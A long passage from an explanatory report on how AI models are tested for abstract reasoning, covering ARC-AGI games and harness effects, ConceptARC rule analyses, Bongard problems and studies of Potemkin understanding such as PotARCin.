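A hidden puzzle is new to a model, but it may not be very different from those the model has practised on. The foundation points out that developers can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. It believes that such training, deliberate or not, has raised scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had evidently seen a lot of ARC material, because while solving a puzzle it referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, ARC's colours for those numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours.

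Chollet's definition counts such practice against a model, but the percentage of puzzles solved does not reflect it. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch on little more than the puzzles themselves, in an hour and a half on one graphics processor. The network solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles, while o3's best score, on a different set of puzzles, was twice as high. But the small network needed only a tiny fraction of o3's training, so Chollet's definition might rank it higher. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of methods, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

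Vakde also observes that the ARC-AGI-1 practice puzzles contain every concept needed for the test puzzles. A solver must find a new rule, but it can build that rule from familiar concepts such as "largest", "inside" and "mirror image". People do this too, so it is not a reason to dismiss the results, but a high score is better evidence that a solver can combine known concepts than that it can form new ones.

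### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can use a few keys, undo a move or, in some games, click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. A player might press a key, notice that a block slides until it hits a wall, guess that the block belongs in a hollow of the same shape, and try to move it there.

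The designers avoided letters, numbers and recognisable pictures, as well as conventions such as green for "go". The first level of each game is easy and serves as a tutorial. Later levels combine what the player has learned, so a player who has only memorised a series of moves will get stuck. The foundation keeps two sets of 55 games hidden and has made 25 easier ones public. It designed the hidden games to differ from the public ones, which should limit the benefit of practising on the public ones.

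A model's score depends on how many actions it uses. For each level that it completes:

level score = (actions in the human baseline / actions by the model)²

Ten people try each game, and the baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who finish it. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that needs 20 gets 25% for the level and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Credit for beating the baseline is capped. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights rise from 1 to 5, so a model that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%.

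This comes closer to Chollet's definition than the earlier tests did, because each action adds experience of the new game. The score still omits two large factors, the model's earlier training and the unlimited time it has to think between actions.

Humans can solve every game in the sense that the foundation included a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it completed every level. That shows the games are possible for people without special training, but not that most people would finish them all. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

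In March 2026, no frontier model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.4, which later solved nearly all the scrambled-alphabet puzzles, scored 0.2%, and the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In May, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were still below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gave two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software around the model.

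### What the two harnesses keep in memory

A language model retains nothing from one request to the next unless its harness supplies the earlier material again. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward the notes a model saves but discards its private reasoning after every move. OpenAI's harness, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, preserves that reasoning in a form that outsiders cannot read. When a game gets long, OpenAI's harness compresses the history instead of cutting it off.

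In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the test harness made GPT-5.6 Sol work out each game afresh at every move, because the model could see its past actions and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and compressed long histories, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

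Other models show differences of a similar size. The table gives their ARC-AGI-3 scores in percent. The scores for the last three models, including Astra's successor GPT-6.2 Astra, come from Faisal.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

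ARC Prize has good reasons to distrust special harnesses. Before the release, it hired researchers to build some for three public games and then tried them on the rest. With one of these harnesses, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The researchers had in effect built part of the solution into the software. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general method. Its harness made models write each game's mechanism as a program, test the program against what had happened in the game and use it to plan. The models scored about 99% on the public games, but part of the credit belongs to the people who thought of the method.

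One can also argue that the standard harness is a good measure of the model itself. It treats every company's model alike, and a model that knows it will forget things can write them down. Knowing what to write down is arguably part of intelligence. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to none, 34 points more than it scored with maximum reasoning effort in the standard harness. Constantin also objects to headlines that compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two models had used different harnesses. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

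The opposing argument is that OpenAI's harness contains no hints about the games. It preserves what the model has already worked out, as ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex do in ordinary use. Nobody would test a person's ability to learn a game by making them forget their reasoning after every move. Memory alone cannot explain the result. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two advantages in OpenAI's July experiment and got only 38.3%, on games that were meant to be easier, so Astra must have been much better at finding the rules.

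OpenAI's harness therefore gives the more informative score on whether a model can find an unfamiliar rule. The standard score is better for comparing companies' models, and it also measures how well a model can continue from its own notes. Models can also do well with readable notes. Frieder's agents for the ARC-AGI-3 contest stored confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in ordinary files, and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with a much smaller model than Astra's competitors use. Alexis Fox and colleagues won the contest's best-paper prize for giving a model a complete history of the game and letting it search that history with code.

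ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. However, the computing was expensive. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games.

### The rules Astra wrote for itself

ARC Prize also looked at how Astra played and found that it turned each unfamiliar game into a compact symbolic model, with logical rules for how things behave and a private shorthand for tracking them. In the game s5i5, for example, its notes included "L8: hub q2 (8↓)", which records the level and the direction a central piece was facing. Other entries listed the lengths of the moving parts and matched each operation to the control that produced it. With notes like these, a player can work out the effect of a series of moves before making them.

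This resembles the abstract model of the surroundings that Minsky, in 1955, wanted a machine to build. Winston's and Lenat's programs started from a vocabulary that people had supplied, but Astra received the s5i5 grid as 4,096 coloured cells and had to work out for itself which of them formed a "hub" and that the hub's direction mattered. ARC Prize did not ask for symbolic rules either, at least if it was still using the prompt it published in March, in which it told models only that they were playing a game, that the goal was to win, and how to reply.

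Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that uses symbolic models of the world, called the finding "extraordinarily vindicating". But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) described his reaction as very tentative and said the key question was how robust the ability is. He expected Astra to do best where a computer can check the answer, and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also regretted that OpenAI had disclosed so little about how the system works.

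The notes support Marcus's view that explicit symbols are useful for this kind of problem. They are weaker evidence that a machine must have symbols built into it, because a neural network can write symbols down and use them as a person uses algebra on paper. Symbols have not been enough on their own. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a solver without any neural network that scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It costs very little to run, and anyone can read its reasoning. Combined with the neural network that had won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, well below the best entries of 2026.

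Astra's almost perfect score on 55 hidden games shows that its success did not depend on a few lucky cases. It also counts against the foundation's claim in March that models, unlike people, can reason well only in fields they know about, because the foundation had designed the games so that knowledge of a field would not help. The result would be less striking if Astra had practised on many imitation games. The foundation had warned that this was possible, and outsiders do not know whether it happened. Every game also has exact rules, a definite way to win and no time pressure, so ARC-AGI-3 cannot settle Marcus's doubt about messier situations, which remains reasonable.

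### New rules from familiar concepts

ARC-AGI-3 is closer than any of the letter-string puzzles to the kind of test that Mitchell recommended in 2021, and the best models now do better on it than most people. Her conclusion that no AI system was anywhere close to humanlike abstraction no longer holds for this kind of task. The models can find a rule that nobody has told them, apply it to a new situation and combine it with others. *Schema* (2026), a paper on Zeng and colleagues' harness, describes how successive levels recombine a game's mechanics into harder puzzles, so a model could hardly finish a game without being able to combine rules.

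It is harder to tell which concepts the models use. The puzzle with the green shapes can also be solved by recolouring whichever object would need the largest rectangular box to enclose it. This rule fits both examples and gives the same answer, so a solver could get full marks without using the size of the objects themselves. To find out more, researchers have asked models to state their rules, and *PotARCin* (2026) tests whether a model that produces the right grid can use the same rule in closely related tasks. Games give stronger evidence than single grids because a wrong rule is likely to fail at some later level, though an unusual rule that always predicts the right outcome would not.

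The tests also provide little evidence about whether AI systems can form fundamentally new concepts. The puzzles' designers deliberately limited them to objects, shapes, simple physics and goals, which people understand in infancy or soon after. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require a solver to come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

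## ConceptARC: which concepts lie behind right answers

A solver can get the ARC puzzle with the green shapes right without using the size of the objects, so good performance on such puzzles does not prove competence. A wrong answer does not prove incompetence either, since someone who understands "inside" may colour the wrong cell by accident. *On Evaluating Abstraction and Analogy in Humans and Machines* therefore recommends supplementing accuracy with checks of whether an AI system can handle variations of a task and how it solves the task. Researchers have made both checks with ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the ARC format.

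### Sixteen concepts and 480 test grids

Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, chose 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "above and below" and "count", and wrote ten puzzles by hand for each. Every puzzle has three test grids, for a total of 480. The puzzles for one concept differ a lot. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver keeps only objects with the same shape, and in another, only lines with the same orientation. In a third, a grey line divides the grid in two, and the solver copies both halves if they are identical and otherwise only the left half. A shortcut might work for one of these puzzles but is unlikely to work for all three.

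People found the puzzles easy, as Moskvichev and colleagues had intended. With three attempts at each grid, participants got more than 90% right on 11 of the concepts and more than 80% on the other five. GPT-4 scored below 30% on 15 of the 16. People's mistakes often showed that they had understood the concept. For example, one person correctly copied an object into a blue rectangle but then deleted the original.

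### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

Two years later, reasoning models could match people's scores. To study how they did it, Mitchell and others gave the 480 grids to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025). Each model had one attempt and had to state its rule in words and give the answer. When the grids were in text form, with a number for each colour, o3 got 77.1% right, Gemini 66.0% and Claude 60.2%. People in the 2023 study, who saw images, got 73% right on their first attempt.

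The team then compared each stated rule with the one the puzzle's designers intended. They called a rule unintended if it fitted all the examples but relied on something else, and incorrect if it did not fit them.

In one of the puzzles, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. This simplified version shows how another rule can fit:

Example:

```
0 2 2 0        0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0
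8 8 0 0   →    8 8 0 0
0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0
0 0 4 4        0 0 0 0
```

New grid:

```
0 6 6 0
0 0 0 0
0 0 1 1   →    ?
0 0 0 0
3 3 0 0
```

Gemini's rule was to list the objects from smallest to largest, put objects of equal size in order of their colour numbers, and remove the first two. The three objects in the example are the same size, so the rule orders them by colour number, removes 2 and 4, and keeps 8, which is correct. In the new grid, it removes 1 and 3 and keeps the 6s at the top, but the intended answer keeps the 1s in the middle.

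The numbers are arbitrary labels, and in this puzzle 1 stands for blue. Gemini's rule fitted every example but produced a wrong grid. If blue had been 9, the same rule would have given the right answer. Claude stated the intended rule, while o3 proposed removing all the smallest objects, which did not fit every example.

An unintended rule can also lead to the right answer. In another puzzle, the input is a row of colours and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the colours that occur least often, put their numbers in order and take the second smallest. This rule has nothing to do with the middle, but it happened to give the right colour.

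The table shows the rules behind right answers, in percent. The models could write and run code in these tests, but this did not improve their scores on text.

| Solver | Grids right | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
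| People | 73 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

About 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. In the run without code, o3 scored 77.1%, and almost 32% of its right answers came with such a rule. The models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and values, while people's more often mentioned objects, shapes and lines.

### How fair the comparison is

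The team could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's right answers because they were missing or unclear, which is the biggest gap in the human data. If all of those rules were unintended or incorrect, 26% of people's right answers would rest on such rules, almost the same share as o3's. That is very unlikely, and if the unclassified rules were like the others, the share would be about 9%. People therefore probably used the intended concepts more often than o3 did, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The 2023 study also collected no rules for wrong answers, so nobody knows how often people found an unintended rule and got the grid wrong.

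Another problem is that people saw coloured images while the models received numbers. People who had to work from rows of digits might also look for patterns in the digits. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that ARC puzzles are far harder for people when presented as digits. Beger and colleagues reply that nobody has tested whether people would use the same shortcuts, and that they are only challenging the claim that high scores on number grids show humanlike abstraction. Their results count against that claim but do not show how much of the difference between people and models comes from the format.

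When o3 worked from images and could run code, 30% of its right answers still came with unintended or incorrect rules. This is only partial evidence against an effect of the format, because o3 may have used the code to turn the images back into numbers.

A stated rule may also differ from the process that produced the answer. Beger and colleagues found that o3's rule matched its grid in 98% of the text cases they could check, whether or not the grid was right. This makes the rules useful evidence, though a model could still state a rule it didn't use. The rules also varied between attempts. When each model attempted 48 of the grids three times, its rule fell into the same class all three times on only about 55% of them. The overall percentages hardly changed, so they describe a model's general tendency better than its method on any one puzzle.

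The team's members classified the rules themselves, and two of them had helped design ConceptARC. Still, the results do not seem arbitrary, since pairs of annotators who independently classified the same 192 rules agreed on about 85% of them.

The age of the models matters more, because all three date from 2025 and Beger and colleagues did not repeat the rule study with newer ones. They gave a later model, GPT-5.2, the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as `@` and `#` in place of the digits. Its score fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. They take this as a sign that training on ARC puzzles had made the model depend on the usual digits. Unfamiliar symbols may also be harder for a language model to process, but under either explanation its ability did not transfer fully to the new symbols. GPT-5.2 is well behind the best models of late 2026, so the 27%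 figure should not be applied to them.

### Failures of sight and failures of reasoning

When the tasks were shown as images, the models understood more than their scores indicated. Without code, o3 got 5.6% of the grids right. With code it got 29.2% right, but it stated the intended rule for 40.0%. The difference was larger for Gemini, which got 5.8% right and stated the intended rule for 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly in the wrong place, so they could find the right rule and still get the grid wrong.

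Bongard problems, published by the Russian computer scientist Mikhail Bongard in 1970, raise the same question. Each puzzle has six pictures on each side, and one contrasts triangles with quadrilaterals. In *Bongard in Wonderland*, Wüst, Woydt and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's o1 solved 43 of the original hundred. When they asked it to suggest several possible rules for each problem, the right rule was among them for 72. o1 could apparently often think of the right rule but could not tell from the pictures that it was right.

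Models also had trouble applying a rule they were given. Wüst and colleagues told them that one problem was about whether spirals turn clockwise or anticlockwise, and none of the models classified all twelve spirals correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o called almost all of them clockwise. Even o1, which solved 44 problems in at least two of three attempts, managed to both classify every picture by the right rule and include that rule among its suggestions on only 14 of those problems.

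To separate perception from reasoning, Wang and colleagues had models describe each picture in words before they looked for a rule. The models described one picture at a time, so the descriptions could not reveal what the pictures had in common. Describing the pictures first raised GPT-4o's score on a computer-generated set of Bongard problems from 62% to 73%. Across three kinds of puzzle, the team traced about 80% of the models' failures to errors in perception.

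That figure probably understates the reasoning failures, because Wang and colleagues counted only the first mistake in each attempt. When the descriptions reduced GPT-4o's mistakes in seeing, its mistakes in finding the rule rose from 5 to 12 per hundred Bongard problems. Earlier mistakes had apparently hidden some of its faulty reasoning.

Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, found a similar mixture. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 44 of the original problems, and 51 when it could also write programs to check its rules. The average person in the study by Wüst and colleagues solved 47. Programs helped with precise comparisons, such as where to draw the line between "elongated" and "compact", but not when the model never thought of the right rule. In one problem, the rule is that a triangle lies on the concave side of an arc. The models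 could recognise triangles and concave shapes separately in other problems but failed to combine the two concepts here, which better perception alone might not fix.

### A hundred puzzles for each concept

ConceptARC has only ten puzzles per concept, and they have been online since 2023, so newer models may have trained on them. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a program that generates new puzzles by combining a layout, a way of selecting objects and an operation. For example, it can take a grid with a hollow rectangle, select the objects inside the rectangle and colour them green. If it selects the objects above another object instead, the puzzle is about "above and below". The resulting set, ConceptARC-100, has 1,600 puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. People reviewed all the puzzles and corrected the 6.2% that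 were inconsistent or ambiguous.

Mondorf and colleagues tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download, so that others could reproduce the results. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It got at least one grid right in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. In 70% of the puzzles, it got some grids right and others wrong, as we would expect if its rules covered only some of the cases.

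Getting all ten right is a demanding criterion, though. A solver that knew every rule but made a careless mistake on one grid in twenty would meet it only about 60% of the time. The new puzzles also have no human score for comparison. Still, Qwen3.5-27B made far too many mistakes for occasional carelessness to explain them all.

The model's counting results suggest that some of its concepts are tied to a particular format. It got 91% of the counting grids right in the original ConceptARC but only 33% in the new set. The original puzzles usually show the count as a separate bar, while the new ones show it as coloured stripes over the input grid. Someone who can count the objects should be able to show the number either way, once the examples make the format clear. The model may have had trouble drawing the stripes rather than counting, or it may have seen the original puzzles in training.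 In either case, its high score on the original set was a poor predictor of its score on new puzzles about the same concept.

Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on the new puzzles. With three examples of each puzzle, it got all ten test grids right in 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so in 58%, more than any of the language models, which had only three examples. The network could therefore learn many of these rules reliably, but it needed far more examples than the puzzles were designed to require.

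The team also recorded each language model's internal activity just after it had read a puzzle's examples, and checked which puzzles produced similar activity. In Qwen3.5-27B, two puzzles that shared an operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, produced more similar activity than two puzzles with different operations in up to 73% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. At the same point in the network, the figure for puzzles that shared one of the 16 concepts was about 65%. The figure for operations fell only slightly, to 72%, when the team matched the puzzles for visual similarity, so the model was not just grouping grids that looked alike.

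The model thus treats "recolour what is inside" as closer to "recolour what is above" than to "remove what is inside". This is a real abstraction, because it ignores many differences between the puzzles, but the designers used a different one to organise them. Nobody has checked whether people would also group the puzzles by operation, so the model's abstraction is not clearly less humanlike. Mondorf and colleagues also caution that they have found only a correlation, since they did not change the model's internal activity to see whether its answers would change.

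### Whether a machine's concepts need to match ours

Beger and colleagues do not regard unintended rules as incorrect. They accept that reasoning unlike a human's can be an advantage, for instance in finding new patterns in protein sequences. But they think machines that work with people need to share people's abstractions to generalise as people expect and explain themselves clearly.

There is a good case that an unintended rule need not be a fault. A few examples always fit many rules, and a rule is not more correct just because the designers intended it. Some of the rules the team classified as unintended also seem sensible. In a puzzle about "inside and outside", Gemini changed magenta cells to black if they touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid. A mathematician might define the outside of a shape similarly, as the region from which one can reach the edge without crossing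 the shape's boundary.

Other unintended rules work only by luck. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude had to find the one at the bottom. It chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This often works, because the shapes on top hide part of the one below, and it would have worked on all three test grids. But it would fail if a shape higher in the pile were thin or had a hole.

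Going by the percentages that Beger and colleagues report for text with code, o3 got the grid right 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one. Gemini's figures were 95% and 54%. Part of the gap may arise because harder puzzles lead to both unintended rules and mistakes. The comparison also favours the intended rule, since the designers used it to decide which answers were right. Even so, an unintended rule that fits the examples is not a reliable substitute if it fails on nearly half the new grids.

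It is therefore more useful to ask whether a rule depends on something that could change without affecting the pattern. Gemini's rule about colour numbers depends on the numbering, so it is faulty by any standard, including that of the 1955 proposal, which did not ask for humanlike concepts. Its rule about reaching the edge has no such dependence and is at most an unusual way of describing what people mean by "outside". The team counted both kinds of rule as unintended, so the 27% for o3 better measures how often its concepts differed from people's than how often they were defective.

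Differences that are not defects can still cause trouble when people and machines work together. A machine that has learned "remove the two smallest" will do what a person means by "remove the top and bottom ones" as long as the top and bottom objects are the smallest. The misunderstanding will stay hidden until a large object is on top.

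## Stating a rule and using it: Potemkin understanding and PotARCin

A model that states the intended rule for a puzzle may still be unable to do anything else with it. Teachers usually assume that a student who can define a haiku can probably also recognise and write one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this assumption is safe for people but not for language models. They call a model's apparent grasp of a concept Potemkin understanding if it would be convincing in a person but hides mistakes no person would make. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

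### What passing an exam shows

The argument has five steps:

1. There are countless possible ways to misunderstand a concept, but people misunderstand it in only a few of them, and they do so systematically. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way.
2. A small set of questions, called a keystone, can therefore rule out every human misunderstanding. A person who answers them all correctly must have understood the concept.
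3. A language model may misunderstand concepts in ways that no person does.
4. Such a model could answer all the keystone questions correctly and still misunderstand the concept, because examiners choose their questions to expose human mistakes.
5. So an exam designed for people is a valid test of a model only if the model's possible misunderstandings are the same as people's.

In the formal version, an interpretation f labels every relevant piece of text, such as a proposed definition or example, as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f\*, and H is the set of interpretations that people can have. A set of questions S is a keystone if it is as small as possible and meets this condition:

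if f is in H, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

The condition applies only to interpretations in H. A model has Potemkin understanding if its f agrees with f\* on every question in S but differs from f\* on at least one question outside S.

The fifth step is stronger than the argument needs. The exam would still work if a model's misunderstandings differed from people's, provided the questions ruled those out too, and an examiner who knew how models go wrong could write such questions. The definition also treats every mistake alike. Someone who understands haikus but miscounts a syllable labels one poem wrongly, so their f is not quite f\*, even though the error is one of performance, not competence.

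The first step is the most doubtful. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions and standard problems and pass exams without understanding much. *How Students (Mis)understand Conditionals and Loops* (2026) reports that programming students hold several notions of a concept at once, and that their misconceptions are sometimes fragile guesses rather than settled beliefs. Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept* covers research by Celeste Kidd and her colleagues, who found that people often have different concepts of something as ordinary as a penguin. Still, nobody in that research confused penguins with albatrosses, and a long exam with varied questions is hard to pass by memory alone. The first step is therefore roughly true of such exams, but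 it is much less likely to hold for a single definition, which Mancoridis and colleagues used as their keystone.

### Defining a concept and then using it

The test covers 32 concepts from three areas: 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku and slant rhyme; 9 ideas from game theory, such as Nash equilibrium; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, first had to define each concept. They then had to decide whether examples fitted it, produce an example that met extra conditions, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit.

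The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had given a correct definition, it still got about 28% of the classifications, 40% of the new examples and 40% of the edits wrong. (The paper prints 0.55 for classification because it doubles that error rate, so that 1 means guessing.)

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to supply the last word of the third line in a poem whose first line ended in "out", it chose "soft". It then seemed to recognise, when asked, that the two words do not rhyme. GPT-4o also stated correctly that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third. But when asked for the third side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, it gave an impossible length, since the answer must be between 5 and 9.

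Results differ widely between the areas, which the averages don't show. After defining the game theory concepts correctly, Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every time they had to produce an example of one. Claude 3.5 made no mistakes in producing or editing examples of psychological biases. The extra conditions in the game theory tasks probably explain part of this difference. A model might have to construct a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. A person could understand Pareto optimality and still get that wrong. Classifying biases is hard for a different reason. The examples were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the correct answer was defined as the majority view of three psychologists.

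Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a stricter keystone. They counted a model as understanding a concept if it got ten further classifications right after passing the keystone. Models met this standard 19% of the time when the keystone was only a definition, and 40% of the time when it also included four correct classifications. A longer exam is therefore better evidence about models too, though it was still far from conclusive for these models.

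A model's misunderstanding could be consistent, like that of a person who thinks haikus have lines of five, eight and five syllables. To check, Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce examples and non-examples of each concept and then, in a separate conversation, judge whether each one fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, but o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models from early 2025, did so only about 2% of the time.

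Reasoning models did no better on a more general check, in which a model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers. Overall, the grades differed from those expected 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues count every such case as a misunderstanding, whether the answer or the grade was wrong. In their example, Claude correctly said that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. But in half of the check, the model was meant to put a subtle error in each answer, so a model that failed to add a real error could also seem to contradict itself.

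### The missing baseline and newer models

Nobody gave the same tasks to people. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they support this with examples chosen to show it. The LessWrong post also criticises the lack of a human baseline, though its writer doubts that people would fail 20% to 30% of the time and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly. The post understates the failures, because it halves all three error rates when only the classification rate had been doubled.

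Researchers do not appear to have repeated the test on newer models, but two studies from 2026 come close. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to produce something with a certain property and then judge whether it had that property. The models sometimes disagreed with themselves. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they averaged 0.89 when judging their own valid examples of a concept and 0.67 when judging their own invalid ones.

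The same study gives a reason not to treat consistency as understanding. More consistent models were also more likely to repeat medical mistakes that doctors had identified. Much of this link came from a single test, which measured whether a model would accept its own incomplete reasoning. A model that approves whatever it has written will look consistent, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from a stable grasp of a concept.

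Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, tested whether models can recognise a good definition. They took thousands of definitions from an international standard and made small changes that falsified them, such as deleting "of a neural network" from the definition of a hyperparameter. Most of the five models spotted the false definitions but also rejected many correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 erred the other way, often noticing a problem but accepting the definition anyway. A model may have good reasons to disagree with a standard's wording, but these results make it riskier to assume that models have at least mastered definitions.

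### Five uses of one grid rule

Familiar concepts have a further drawback as test material, because a model has read many definitions of a haiku and may simply repeat one. Claas Beger, Ryan Yi and Melanie Mitchell avoid this in *PotARCin* by using ARC puzzles. Besides the ordinary task of completing a new grid, a model has to use each rule in five ways. The earlier puzzle in which the largest green shape turns magenta can illustrate them, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta:

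```
Valid pair                 Faulty pair

3 3 0 3      6 6 0 3       3 3 0 3      3 3 0 6
3 3 0 0  →   6 6 0 0       3 3 0 0  →   3 3 0 0
0 0 0 3      0 0 0 3       0 0 0 3      0 0 0 3
```

- **Write the rule as a program.** The program has to find the green shapes, pick the largest and recolour it. It must work on the puzzle's own grids and on about 300 others.
- **Sort examples.** The model sees five pairs and must judge all of them correctly.
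- **Make an example.** The model produces a new pair that follows the rule.
- **Repair an example.** Given the faulty pair, the model could restore the single cell to green and turn the square magenta.
- **Work backwards.** Given only the right-hand grid of the valid pair, the model must find a left-hand grid that would lead to it.

Some of these tasks test the concept better than others. In this puzzle, a model could work backwards by turning magenta cells green, without knowing that size matters. Beger, Yi and Mitchell also found that when models had to make examples or work backwards, they often produced the simplest grids that met the requirements.

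The team tested five models twice on 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The table gives the percentages the models got right. The last column is the percentage of puzzles on which a model would succeed at all five uses if its success at each were independent of its success at the others.

| Model | Ordinary answer | Program | Sort | Make | Repair | Backwards | All five | All five if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
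| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 88.0 | 85.8 | 88.2 | 58.2 | 40.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 66.8 | 71.5 | 78.9 | 88.2 | 91.0 | 37.6 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 73.6 | 83.8 | 77.2 | 84.0 | 85.1 | 46.6 | 34.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 56.6 | 42.4 | 64.6 | 68.6 | 76.6 | 20.6 | 8.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 64.5 | 63.5 | 71.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 | 38.6 | 20.1 |

A model's score on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of its score on all five uses. Gemini and Claude had almost the same ordinary score but were 20 points apart on all five uses. Kimi had the lowest ordinary score but did about as well as Claude on all five.

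Because models had probably trained on the public puzzles, the team also made 50 new ones by hand, called P-ARC. On these, ordinary scores ranged from 17% for Kimi to 64% for Claude, and the models succeeded at all five uses only 1% to 8% of the time. The team estimated that the new puzzles are also harder, so lack of practice may not explain the whole drop. Often the models had not found the rule. In 100 attempts, Claude wrote 60 programs that reproduced a puzzle's own grids, but only 25 of these also worked on the further grids. The other 35 followed a rule that fitted the examples but was not quite the intended one.

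Models had particular trouble rejecting wrong grids that people had made. On the new puzzles, they accepted 47% to 71% of these grids, compared with 3% to 24% of pairs that combined one valid example's input with another's output. Human mistakes often come from a plausible but wrong reading of the rule, and some may fit another rule that the examples allow.

### How much of the drop is arithmetic

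Anyone who has to succeed five times in a row will do worse than someone who has to succeed once. A solver who gets each use right 80% of the time, independently of the others, will get all five right on only a third of the puzzles:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

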